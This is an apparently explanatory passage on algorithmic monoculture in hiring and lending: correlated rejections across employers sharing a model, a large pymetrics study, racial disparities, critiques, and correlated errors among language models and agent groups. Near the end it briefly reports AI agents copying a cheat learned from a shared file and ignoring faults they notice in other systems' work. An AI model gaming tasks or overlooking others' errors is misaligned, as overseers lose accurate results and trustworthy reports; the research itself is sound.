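Decisions can be linked even if the systems making them never communicate. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is 10%.

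| How the ten employers screen | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject | Qualified applicants whom at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.00000001% | 65% |
| Two independent models, five employers each | 1% | 19% |
| One shared model | 10% | 10% |

In every row, an audit of any one employer would find the same 10% error rate, and the average applicant suffers one wrongful rejection. With independent models, most people have one or two wrongful rejections, whereas with a shared model, nine in ten have none and the rest have ten each. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring its effect by dividing the observed share of people rejected by every decision-maker by the share expected if the decisions were independent.

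Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If ten decisions at that rate were independent, only about 0.016% of people would be rejected for all ten, although this comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others.

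The study does not establish how many of the rejections were mistakes. It also does not show that shared models alone caused the rejections, because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect several applications. Still, the result differs markedly from ordinary hiring. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, rejections by every company were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently.

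Averages also hid racial differences. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions had a significant disparity against Black applicants that failed the rule, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to calculations like the one with ten employers. These assume that each employer hires everyone above a fixed score, which would mean that independent models create more jobs. If ten employers have one vacancy each, they will hire ten people whether or not they share a model, though sharing one may change who goes without a job. With a shared model, the first employer takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and so on.

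This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture increases unemployment. It is less persuasive about screening, where one repeated mistake can deny a qualified person every interview. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is often worth little to someone who does not get the job. Their argument also depends on a fixed number of places, so it applies less well to a lender that can refuse anyone below a certain score.

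Large language models could extend monoculture to many more decisions, but variety among them seems to help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. Somewhat more people got no interview when firms used different models from the same company than when they chose models at random, but the increase was much larger when every firm used the same model. Better models may not solve the problem. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that improving individual models mostly left the pattern of shared failures in place.

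Tests of a single agent can also miss differences in how a group of agents performs. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, and completed every job only if enough of them went to each. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. With two models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups that saw different numbers completed more jobs. A test of one agent would have measured only how often it chose each service, which would not have shown this difference.

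### Old harms and new mechanisms

Monoculture fits the view that harms carry over from narrow systems to general ones because their causes do. The pymetrics models are narrow systems, and the harm comes from many organisations depending on one supplier. A general-purpose model used in thousands of products, or a more advanced successor, could cause the same harm on a larger scale. The studies of bias in groups give this view more limited support. In them, the kind of harm stays the same, but its size depends on how the agents divide the work and who settles their disagreements.

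Diffusion of responsibility and copied cheating are better evidence for the view that new abilities bring new harms. COMPAS had no ability to notice a fault in another system's work and ignore it, or to learn to cheat by reading a shared file. But neither problem seems to grow steadily with ability. Mythos Preview's teams had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on another, and the accepted cheat also spread among two open models.

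Research on people would have been a better guide to these faults than research on narrow software. Srinivasan and colleagues drew on experiments about bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Vaid predicted from studies of social norms that agents would copy cheating more readily if the group had accepted it, and they did. But agents do not always behave as people do. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that people and agents tended to respond in opposite ways to the same traffic warning.
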